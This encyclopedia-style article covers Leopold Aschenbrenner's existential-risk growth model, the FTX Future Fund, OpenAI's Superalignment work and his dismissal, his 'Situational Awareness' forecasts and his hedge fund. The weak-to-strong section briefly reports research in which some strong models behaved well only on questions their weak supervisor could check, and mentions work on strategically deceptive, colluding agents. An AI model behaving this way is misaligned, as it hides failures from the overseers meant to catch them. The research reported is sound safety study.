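# Leopold Aschenbrenner: the FTX Future Fund, his dismissal from OpenAI, and the hedge fund Situational Awareness LP

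## Early research and the FTX Future Fund, 2020–2022

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a German-born AI researcher and investor. He became widely known in 2024, when OpenAI dismissed him and he published "Situational Awareness", a long essay on how soon AI would overtake people. He then founded a hedge fund of the same name. His record is disputed because he and OpenAI give different reasons for the dismissal, and because the fund reported very large gains before losses forced it to sell all its publicly traded shares in July 2026.

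Some terms come up throughout his career. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or another disaster that would permanently cut off humanity's potential. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many have settled on reducing existential risks, including those from AI.

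Aschenbrenner came to AI through economics and effective altruism. According to Goldman's *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy…* (2025), he entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated first in his class at 19. At 17 he won a grant from the economist Tyler Cowen, who called him an "economics prodigy". He also co-founded Columbia's effective altruism chapter.

### A model of growth and catastrophe

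In his main academic work, Aschenbrenner examines whether faster economic growth makes an existential catastrophe more likely by bringing dangerous technology sooner. He began it in 2019 as a summer fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the economist Philip Trammell supervised him. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute published it as a working paper, *Existential risk and growth*, in 2020.

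The fullest early statement of the model is a preliminary draft, Aschenbrenner (2019), *Existential Risk and Growth*. Its economy has two sectors. One makes ordinary consumption goods, and the other makes safety goods, a category that runs from pollution control to nuclear treaties and laboratory protection. Together they determine the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an existential catastrophe happens:

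δₜ = δ̄ · Cₜ^ε · Hₜ^(−β)

Here δₜ is the hazard rate at time t, Cₜ is total consumption and Hₜ is the total output of safety goods. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, β measures how strongly safety goods lower it, and the constant δ̄ sets the overall level. Humanity's chance of never destroying itself depends only on the area under the curve of δₜ over all future time, and shrinks as that area grows. If the hazard rate stays above some fixed positive level forever, the area is infinite and the chance is zero. Survival therefore requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero quickly enough to keep the area finite.

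The formula uses total consumption and total safety rather than amounts per head, so the size of the economy matters. If both totals double, the hazard rate changes by a factor of 2^(ε−β). With the values Aschenbrenner chose for illustration, ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, it rises by about 7%. He thought ε probably exceeds β, because technological danger seems to have grown over the past century even though the share of output going to safety has apparently grown too. He admitted that he had found no good data on that share.

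The curve bends because what people want changes. In the model, each further unit of consumption adds less to well-being than the one before, and a parameter γ sets how quickly the benefit shrinks. When γ is above 1, the value of staying alive rises faster than consumption. The simulation sets γ to 1.5 and starts from a society in which a year of life is worth four times a year's consumption, for example $80,000 if consumption is $20,000. If consumption per person then quadruples to $80,000, the model's formula makes a year of life worth ten times that, or $800,000.

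In the model, nearly everyone in a poor society works on consumption (about 95% of workers at the simulation's present day), and risk rises with the size of the economy. As people get richer, they value survival more and move workers, and later scientists, into safety. Risk keeps rising for a while because scale still dominates. Eventually safety grows fast enough relative to consumption to outweigh scale, and the hazard rate peaks and then decays exponentially. Economists call such a rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested that income inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops. Others later used the name for a similar pattern in pollution, which is the closer parallel here. The decline in risk doesn't require anyone in the model to care about the distant future, only that people become rich and want to go on living.

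Aschenbrenner simulated 30 years of 2% population growth instead of 1%, which left the economy permanently larger. The hazard rate rose faster at first, and even hundreds of years later an observer would have concluded that growth had made the world more dangerous. But the rate also began to fall sooner, which reduced the total risk over time and raised the long-run chance of survival from 19.3% to 20.8%. A temporary boom that left no lasting gain in output lowered that chance by about 0.17 percentage points. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts, since he set the present hazard rate at about 0.1% a year only because other authors commonly use that figure.

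The result fails under several conditions, most of which he set out himself. If society keeps a fixed share of its resources in safety while ε exceeds β, the hazard rate grows without limit. If γ is 1 or less, people do shift towards safety, but too slowly, and the hazard rate settles at a constant level that makes catastrophe certain in the end. The gloomiest case arises when

(ε − β) / β > αλ / (1 − φ)

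The right-hand side measures how much technological progress a growing population produces. α is the gain in output from new ideas, while λ and φ describe how quickly the returns to research diminish. When the inequality holds, risk grows faster than safety research can reduce it, even if almost everyone works on safety. Aschenbrenner called this case "surprisingly possible". Estimates he cited put the right-hand side between ½ and 2. At the low end, an ε of 0.75 and a β just under 0.5 would satisfy the inequality.

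The most damaging objection came from Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI forecasting who later joined Aschenbrenner's hedge fund. A commenter quoted it under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), the forum post in which Aschenbrenner had shared his draft. The model treats safety policy as one collective decision by the whole world, and Shulman argued that this assumes away nearly all of the problem. A world that decided that way would own no nuclear weapons, whereas real states and firms, however rich, take risks because they fear losing to rivals. Aschenbrenner had conceded in the draft that the world was unlikely to spend optimally on safety, and defended the assumption as a picture of what good institutions might aim at. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but it leaves little support for practical advice to speed up growth. Commenters also objected that the benefits take centuries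 to arrive, and may never arrive if dangerous AI comes within 50 or 100 years.

The philosopher David Thorstad also criticized the earlier paper's hazard function for tying risk to consumption, when the growth of technology is the more plausible source, as Harris (2023) explains in a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper. Trammell and Aschenbrenner rebuilt the model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), which appeared when Aschenbrenner was already running his fund. The new hazard function is δ̄ · A^α · x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the fraction of feasible consumption that society allows itself. (The exponents are not those of the earlier paper.) Technology now raises risk directly, and policy lowers it by restricting consumption.

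The rewritten paper also makes a simpler argument that does not depend on policy. If risk depends only on the level of technology, society must pass through each dangerous level once, and moving faster means spending less time there. According to the paper, this helps only if the world is already on course to become ever safer and every technology that affects risk speeds up together. In one of its examples, protective measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of survival drops to zero.

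The argument also does not carry over cleanly to risks that come from developing something new. If each experiment has a fixed chance of ending in disaster, doing the experiments sooner changes only when a disaster would happen. If risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, faster growth makes this kind of risk worse, according to a passage from the 2025 version reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) still conclude in *Existential Risk and Growth* that the growth rate which minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

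Shulman's point still applies after the revision. According to the 2024 abstract, acceleration can raise risk if policy fails badly enough, and the disagreement is over whether competition between states and companies is that severe a failure.

### The FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 Aschenbrenner moved from studying existential risk to funding work on it through the FTX Future Fund. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) introduced it as a philanthropic fund for projects to improve "humanity's long-term prospects". The fund was part of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the exchange's founder, with major contributions from his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year and said it could in principle give away $1 billion.

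Four people ran the FTX Future Fund at the start: Nick Beckstead, its chief executive; Aschenbrenner; William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism; and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Avital Balwit joined within months. The sums were very large for such a small team, so the fund let other people find the projects. By late June 2022, according to the fund's update on its grantmaking, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million through three routes.

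| Route | How it worked | Grants and investments | Approximate sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | Outsiders received budgets to award | 168 | $31 million |
| Open call | Anyone could apply over three weeks | 69 | $26 million |
| Staff-led | The team found projects itself | 25 | $73 million |

The open call drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the team funded 4%. The team was disappointed because it had hoped that technology founders from outside would start ambitious projects, but most of the good proposals came from people already working in its fields or in effective altruism.

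The team was happier with regranting. Over 100 regrantors received budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. They proposed grants, and staff screened each proposal for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. In one case approval took less than a day, and a law graduate with another job offer pending chose to work on biosecurity instead. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June. After a few months, the team judged the programme better than expected on several counts, but said it was too early to tell whether the new projects would succeed.

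The fund made 76 AI grants, but they totaled only about $20 million, less than it gave to biological risk and disaster recovery ($30 million) or to effective altruism ($34 million). The largest AI grant among the published examples was $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant using a language model. In September 2022 the team offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI.

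Little is documented about Aschenbrenner's own role at the fund. He was on the founding team, and *The Future Fund's regranting program* (Aschenbrenner and Beckstead, 2022) announced the scheme that the team came to rate most highly. The team published its grants under the fund's name, so it is hard to tell which ones he chose or argued for. The fund listed economic growth among its interests, which one forum reader found unusual for effective altruists. It is unclear whether this reflected Aschenbrenner's influence. He had written a paper on growth, but the area received just nine grants and $7 million, and Beckstead and MacAskill had interests of their own.

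### The collapse of November 2022

The Future Fund's grantmaking team resigned on 10 November 2022, as Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. All five members, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, signed the resignation letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*. They wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had funded them. They condemned any deception by FTX's leaders but said they did not yet know what had happened. They expected the fund to be unable to honour many grants it had already promised. Some philosophers were among those whose funding was at risk, as Daily Nous reported in *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants* (2022).

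People who had already received their money worried that they might have to return it, because administrators in a bankruptcy can try to reclaim payments that the failed company made before it collapsed. Readers raised this possibility in comments under the resignation letter, and Reuters reported in April 2023 that academics still feared being forced to repay. The bankruptcy estate later recovered money from some charities, including Effective Ventures, the umbrella body for several effective altruist organisations.

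The fund's money came from fraud, for which a jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023. Ellison, Wang and Singh, the fund's other three named donors, pleaded guilty. Goldman describes the money as essentially looted from FTX's account holders, but adds that there is no evidence that anyone who worked at the fund knew this or did anything illegal. No prosecutor or regulator appears to have accused Aschenbrenner or the other four signatories of anything. Their job was to give the money away, and they did not run the exchange or hold its customers' deposits.

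In a comment under the letter, forum member Kerry Vaughan wrote that complaints about Bankman-Fried's conduct at Alameda Research, the trading firm he had founded before FTX, had circulated among leading effective altruists and reached some members of the Future Fund. Vaughan did not name those members there and expressly did not claim that they knew of any fraud. Two former Alameda employees replied. One called the account inaccurate, particularly about how a group of staff came to leave the firm. The other thought it overstated that point but was broadly right. None of this bears on Aschenbrenner in particular, who was still a teenager when the Alameda staff left in 2018.

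He has said little in public about the episode, though critics brought up the FTX link again when his own fund ran into trouble in 2026. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Goldman quotes, he recalled a tiny team for whom "from one day to the next, it was all gone", and called the experience "incredibly tough". He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and lost his job there before the interview.

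## The Superalignment team and the dismissal of April 2024

Four months after FTX collapsed, Aschenbrenner (2023) argued in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* that far fewer people were working on alignment than outsiders assumed. He estimated that there were about 300 worldwide, compared with perhaps 100,000 researchers making AI more capable, and counted about seven people on the OpenAI team closest to the problem. He thought that most existing research avoided the central difficulty, but that an ambitious, well-funded effort could solve it. A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that Aschenbrenner seemed to understand the difficulties no better than the researchers he was criticizing, and doubted that money and the working habits of mainstream AI research would be enough.

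OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Their stated goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date.

Aschenbrenner was one of the team's first members. In June 2024 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that its task was to find a successor to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of shaping how chatbots behave. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they rate highly. This works only as long as people can tell good answers from bad, and nobody could reliably rate a million lines of complex code written by a system far more capable than they are.

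### Weak-to-strong generalization

The team published its first results in December 2023, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Aschenbrenner was one of the paper's twelve authors, with Collin Burns and Pavel Izmailov listed first. The researchers wanted to know whether a weak supervisor could train a much stronger system without limiting it to the supervisor's level. No superhuman system existed to test this on, so they used a small AI model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

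The experiment had four steps. The researchers trained the small model on a task using correct answers. They had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes, and trained the large model on those flawed labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done. They summarised the outcome in a figure called the performance gap recovered:

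performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Here "student" is the score of the large model trained on flawed labels, and "ceiling" is its score when trained on correct ones. Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right, the student score is 75% and the ceiling is 90%. The large model has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so it has recovered 50% of the gap. A result of 0% would mean that the large model did no better than the small one, and 100% that it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

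Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but by how much depended on the task. On 22 language datasets, plain training typically recovered more than 20% of the gap, and sometimes over half with the largest students. On chess puzzles, it recovered over 40% when the two models were close in size and almost nothing when the supervisor was much smaller. Students did worst at predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, recovering only about 10%. That task is the closest to the team's real problem, because reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on such predictions.

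The authors argued that a large model already has much of the relevant knowledge from its general training, so weak labels need only show it which task to perform. But it may also learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes. To discourage this, they added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for keeping its own confident answers when the labels disagreed. On the language tasks, this raised the recovered share to nearly 80% where the difference between the models was greatest. A student based on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 under a supervisor no better than GPT-2, a 2019 model.

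The paper presented this as a proof of concept, and no single method worked well on all three kinds of task. It also described two ways the experiment might be easier than the real problem. A superhuman model may be very good at predicting human errors because it has read so much human writing, and so may copy them more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's errors. The large models had also seen people perform similar tasks in their training data, whereas a future system might have abilities that no person has demonstrated.

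Later work explained part of the effect and found a more serious weakness. In 2024, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur showed that, in a simplified mathematical setting, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the amount by which the two disagree. The student therefore improves on its supervisor by disagreeing with it, provided it can represent the right answer. Also in 2024, Yang and colleagues gave strong models a second goal that conflicted with alignment. Some models behaved well on questions within the weak supervisor's knowledge and badly on questions outside it, the failure a human supervisor would be least able to notice.

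*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) drops the assumption that weak labels always help and has the strong model judge when it needs them. The method worked in all the paper's experiments, but the models differed only in size. The paper notes that future systems may also differ in reasoning and planning, and lists deception by the strong model as an open concern. By October 2026, researchers were applying the approach to groups of AI agents that deceive strategically, the subject of *When Agents Collude* (2026). The 2023 paper gave researchers a measurable version of the problem that they still use, but it did not produce the successor method the team was looking for.

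### Two documents and a dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner four months after the paper appeared. Most of what is known comes from his own account on the Dwarkesh Podcast, published on 4 June 2024, in the same week as his essay "Situational Awareness". The two important documents in his account are an internal security memo, which he later sent to members of OpenAI's board, and a brainstorming document on preparing for AGI, which he sent to three outside researchers. OpenAI called only the brainstorming document a leak.

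In his 2023 security memo, he called OpenAI's protections "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing its key research secrets or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and some of the company's leaders, and says most found it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he describes as a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members. The board then pressed management about security. Within days he learned that management was very unhappy with him, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning. By his account, someone in that department told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

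Aschenbrenner places the brainstorming document a couple of months after the team's launch, which dates it to around September 2023. He says he spent a day on it and wanted the three researchers' comments. Before sending it, he removed a reference to a future computing cluster. A link to internal slides remained, but it did not work for outsiders.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and reinstated him within days after nearly all the staff signed a letter demanding his return. Aschenbrenner did not sign. He thought the board had lost the staff's trust and should probably resign, but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace it. He says he was still promoted a few months before his own dismissal, with Sutskever's warm support.

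In spring 2024 he was called to a conversation with a lawyer, which he says soon became hostile. The lawyer asked for his views on AGI, how secure it should be and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had done during the board crisis. OpenAI then spoke to some of his colleagues, searched his files and messages, found the brainstorming document and dismissed him.

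Aschenbrenner says that when he asked what in the document was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He answered that the Superalignment team had publicly announced a four-year plan in July 2023, which ran to 2027. That plan set a deadline for solving alignment, not a date for AGI. However, OpenAI had written in the same announcement that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, so the line revealed very little if he describes it accurately.

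He says the company also gave him three other grounds:

- The earlier warning over the security memo. He quotes the company as telling him that this was why the outcome was "a firing and not a warning".
- Holding back during the investigation. He had not at first remembered who had received the brainstorming document, which was by then more than six months old.
- Discussing policy in ways the company disliked. He had told outside researchers, one of them at a think tank, that he expected AGI to become a government project, and OpenAI also cited a private message he had sent to a colleague.

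### Three accounts compared

In April 2024, The Information was the first to report that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, the second author of the December paper, for alleged leaking, citing one person with knowledge of the situation. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK's summary of the report. OpenAI did not immediately answer questions from Hemmadi (2024) for *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*, and in June it did not respond to Transformer for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. It gave its fullest reply in July 2024, in a statement from a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, to The New York Times. The Times article also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

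| Point | The Information, April 2024 | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for dismissal | Alleged leaking | Leaking was the main stated ground, with others added | Leaking of internal information |
| What leaked | Unclear | A brainstorming document with nothing sensitive in it | No public details |
| Security memo | Not reported | The reason he lost his job instead of receiving a second warning | His security concerns "did not lead to his separation" |
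| Company politics | He was an ally of Sutskever, who had tried to remove Altman | A lawyer questioned his loyalty and his conduct in the board crisis | No public reply |
| Basis | One unnamed person | His memory of events he took part in | A spokesperson's statement |

All three accounts agree that OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and cited leaking. The Times also reported that he had sent the board a memo on security, and Bourgeois thanked him for "the concerns Leopold raised while at OpenAI", so the memo's existence is not in doubt. He is the only source for the formal warning, the remark about racism, the lawyer's questions and the contents of the brainstorming document. He is also the only source for the claim that sharing such drafts with outsiders was normal, though he says a few dozen former colleagues were astonished when he told them why he was fired. OpenAI has not addressed any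 of these points in its public replies.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about whether the security memo contributed to his dismissal. Aschenbrenner does not claim that it was the only reason. By his account, the brainstorming document alone would have earned him a warning, and the earlier warning made the penalty heavier. Leaking could have been the ground for dismissal even if OpenAI treated him more harshly because of the memo, but the spokesperson's statement seems to rule out any role for the memo. The written warning or a record of the final meeting would probably settle the matter, but neither side has published either document.

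According to the Times, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and copied details of its technology from an employee forum, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its AI. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not inform the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The Times took this to be the incident Aschenbrenner had alluded to on the podcast. Bourgeois, however, said that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner "joined the company".

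If so, the incident cannot have happened a few weeks after he wrote a memo as an employee. His equity supports OpenAI's dates. He says that when he was dismissed in April 2024 he was just short of his "cliff", the point at which an employee first earns shares. Cliffs usually come after a year, which would mean he joined after April 2023. Either he meant a different incident or his account has the order wrong. A correction to the podcast transcript favours the first explanation. It withdraws an earlier link because the linked item "was not the major security incident Leopold was referring to", but it does not identify the right one.

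Some press accounts have added to the confusion. NDTV reported that he had been told the shared document was the reason for his dismissal, and cited his remark about the security memo as support. Gizmodo wrote that the two men had allegedly leaked to journalists, a claim neither OpenAI nor Aschenbrenner has made publicly. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* guessed that the leak concerned Q*, a rumoured OpenAI project on reasoning, but offered no evidence beyond the researchers' backgrounds.

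Former colleagues who spoke to Goldman disagreed about what Aschenbrenner was like to work with. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, said his plan for marking ChatGPT's output as machine-written had languished until Aschenbrenner took it up. Others found Aschenbrenner arrogant and needlessly rude to senior staff. Two people said they overheard him at a holiday party telling Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had. Both men denied it through representatives, and Goldman reports that the alleged remark played no part in the dismissal. Aschenbrenner concedes that he was probably annoying about security and not always diplomatic. He says OpenAI could reasonably have parted with him openly over their disagreements.

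At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former board member Helen Toner testified that the board had dismissed Altman in November 2023 over a pattern of behaviour "related to his honesty and candor" (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of persistent lying. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had thought dismissal appropriate and had sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. This makes it easier to see why OpenAI's management might later have asked Aschenbrenner, an ally of Sutskever, about his loyalty, but it is not evidence that they did. No testimony about Aschenbrenner's own dismissal appears to have come out of the case.

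### What followed at OpenAI

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team the same month. Two other safety researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had already left, as Fortune (2024) noted. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had used the promise of 20% of its computing power to recruit people and then decided not to keep that promise. Jeremy Kahn's article in Fortune that May supports his account, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received the promised share.

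The departures also drew attention to the agreements OpenAI asked people to sign when they left. Kokotajlo said he stood to lose equity he had already earned unless he promised never to criticise the company, and he refused to promise. Aschenbrenner's case was milder because his shares had not yet vested. OpenAI offered him equity worth close to $1 million if he signed. He declined, saying "freedom is priceless". After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and would release most former employees from the promise.

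On 4 June, the day the interview came out, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to tolerate open disagreement, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish staff for going public, even with confidential information, if no such channel existed or it had failed. Aschenbrenner was not among the seven who signed by name, but his story closely fits their complaint. He had taken a concern to the board under his own name and says he received a warning for it. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected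 that the last demand would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement, and that colleagues would stop trusting them with sensitive work.

The same conflict arose again in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" in handling sensitive information. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), Balesni believes they were dismissed for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, while OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. As in 2024, OpenAI did not publicly identify the information, but this time the outsiders in Korbak's case were from METR, an evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident.

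## The 2024 essay and the fund's rise to June 2026

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* (2024) two months after OpenAI dismissed him. The 165-page essay covers topics from alignment to a possible war with China, but the fund is based on its forecasts of how fast AI would improve and how much hardware and electricity that would take.

### Counting orders of magnitude

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the essay's first chapter, he measured progress in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. He wrote that the computing power used to train leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly 3.2 times, and that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given result at about the same pace. Multiplied together, the two trends make "effective compute" grow about tenfold a year.

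He tested this on the four years between GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023). OpenAI used 3,000 to 10,000 times more computing power to train GPT-4 than it had used for GPT-2, an increase of 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. He credited algorithms with another one or two orders of magnitude. By his rough comparison, models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student.

Aschenbrenner expected computing power to add two to three orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, and algorithms to add one to three. Four years of the steady trend would give a combined 10,000-fold increase. His best guess was 100,000-fold, which would require computing power, algorithms or both to improve faster than the trend. He argued that a second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would probably produce models that outperform experts.

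He added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", by which he meant changes that let a model use more of what it has already learned, such as giving it tools or letting it reason in steps. He cited tests by the evaluator METR in which GPT-4 completed 5% of a set of tasks before further training, 20% in its released version, and nearly 40% in later versions with better training and tools.

He expected the largest gain to come from letting models think for longer. GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words), which he equated with a few minutes of human thought, and millions of tokens would correspond to months. Extrapolating from research on the board game Hex, he suggested that 10,000 times more thinking might improve a model as much as 1,000 times more computing power in training.

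He concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is what he meant by AGI. Millions of automated researchers could then compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. But he also noted that developers were running out of internet text to train on, and he saw "a very real chance things stall out".

### Chips, power, money and secrets

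If the trend continued, each generation of models would need far larger data centres. Aschenbrenner gave these rough estimates:

| Year | Largest training cluster, in Nvidia H100 chips or equivalent | Cost of that cluster | Its power demand | Worldwide AI investment that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions of dollars | 0.1 gigawatts | $150 billion |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | $500 billion |
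| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | $2 trillion |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | $8 trillion |

He expected electricity to be the tightest limit, because the grid had little spare capacity and new plants take years to build. The 2030 cluster alone would use more than a fifth of US electricity production. He proposed generating the power from natural gas. About 1,200 new wells could fuel that cluster, 40 rigs could drill them in under a year, and the power plants would cost about $100 billion. He thought climate commitments and slow permits were the real obstacles.

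He worried less about chip factories, because AI took under 10% of the most advanced output of TSMC, the leading manufacturer. But the specialised memory that AI chips need was already scarce, and so was the capacity to package it with processors. He thought revenue would justify the spending, and extrapolated that a big technology company could be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026.

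In the essay, Aschenbrenner also returned to the security concern he had raised in his OpenAI memo. He predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese state within 12 to 24 months, and that the US government would start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He ended the chapter on spending by hinting to investors that the boom was "still not even close to fully priced in".

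### The record so far

His forecasts about infrastructure, on which the fund mainly depended, have been the most accurate. Epoch AI, a research group, put the largest AI data centre at 946 megawatts in June 2026 and projected one of 1,037 megawatts for that October. Those figures are very close to the gigawatt he forecast, although he was describing a single training cluster and several companies use the 946-megawatt site. Spending has exceeded his estimate. The research firm CreditSights projected that the largest cloud companies alone would spend $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to the newsletter *Investing in the Singularity*.

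He was also right that models would soon gain from thinking longer. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to do this, in September 2024. He had expected models to master GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, within one or two model generations. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a commentator's scorecard of his predictions, the best score was about 60% when he wrote the essay and had reached 94% by May 2026.

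AI revenue initially kept to Aschenbrenner's schedule, with Microsoft's AI business reaching $13 billion a year in January 2025. But by the middle of that year, AI revenue was growing more slowly than the doubling every six months that he had assumed for his $100 billion milestone.

His political forecasts have done worse. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that by May 2026 Washington had loosened its controls on chip exports and Congress had not approved trillions of dollars for AI. The government project he predicted is not due until 2027 or 2028, and AGI is not due until the end of 2027. His deadline for the leak to China passed in June 2026, but outsiders have no good way to check whether it happened.

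Critics of the method mainly doubt its inference from computing power to ability. Some effective altruists dismissed the essay's graphs as sketches and saw no rigorous basis for its estimates of unhobbling or for converting tokens into hours of human work. Aschenbrenner himself had called comparisons with human intelligence "difficult and flawed". The objection is a serious one to his date for AGI, but it matters less for the fund, which could profit as long as companies kept building data centres, whether or not AGI followed.

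The originality of the forecasts is also open to question. An AI governance expert told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had taken what was "already common wisdom" in the leading labs and packaged it well. This is a minor criticism of an investor, who only needs to know something before the market does.

### Founding the fund

Aschenbrenner had announced an investment firm by the time the essay was circulating, and in June Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) described him as the founder of one focused on AGI. Later accounts date the fund's launch to July or November 2024. A regulatory filing by its main vehicle, Situational Awareness Partners LP (2025), dates its first sale to investors to 1 November 2024, so July can only refer to an earlier stage of setting up the fund.

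The starting capital is less certain. Some reports put it at just over $100 million. Syz Group, a Swiss financial firm, gives about $225 million, and a briefing by Valyu (2026) attributes all of it to Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. At the end of 2024 the fund reported owning $254.8 million of US shares. If it had started with only $100 million, it would have had to borrow heavily or raise much more within two months, so the higher figure seems more likely.

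The other named early backers were Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and his investing partner Daniel Gross. Friedman reportedly got to know Aschenbrenner after reading one of his blog posts in 2023. Carl Shulman, who had criticized Aschenbrenner's early growth model, became director of research. The minimum investment was $5 million, and many investors agreed to leave their money in for years, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet*. By March 2026 the main vehicle had raised $1.76 billion from 93 investors. The firm had eight employees at its peak, four of whom worked on investments.

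Aschenbrenner described the fund as a combination of investment firm and intellectual hub for AI, Hedgeweek reported. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, he predicted that "capital will really matter" in the decade after AGI and that his team would understand AI far better than New York's money managers. When one investor asked why he had not started a venture capital fund, which would back private start-ups, he answered that AGI would affect the whole economy, so only the largest and most easily traded markets could capture its full value.

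He moved so quickly that some former colleagues suspected he had prepared the fund while still at OpenAI. Goldman reports this only as speculation.

### Turning the forecast into positions

Aschenbrenner looked for companies that controlled whatever AI developers would run short of, including power, memory and data-centre space. Blarkad's *Situational Awareness LP* lists six stocks in the fund's first disclosed portfolio. Three of them, Vistra, Talen and Constellation, produce electricity and made up 43% of the total. The largest holding was Marvell, which designs data-centre chips. Vertiv and Modine sell cooling equipment.

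Goldman (2026) reported in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* that by the end of 2025 the fund's largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, whose fuel cells can generate power on site. The fund also owned shares in Bitcoin miners such as Core Scientific, IREN and Cipher Mining, which it valued more for their powerful grid connections than for Bitcoin. Miners had already built large sites with these connections and could rent them to AI companies that would otherwise wait years for electricity.

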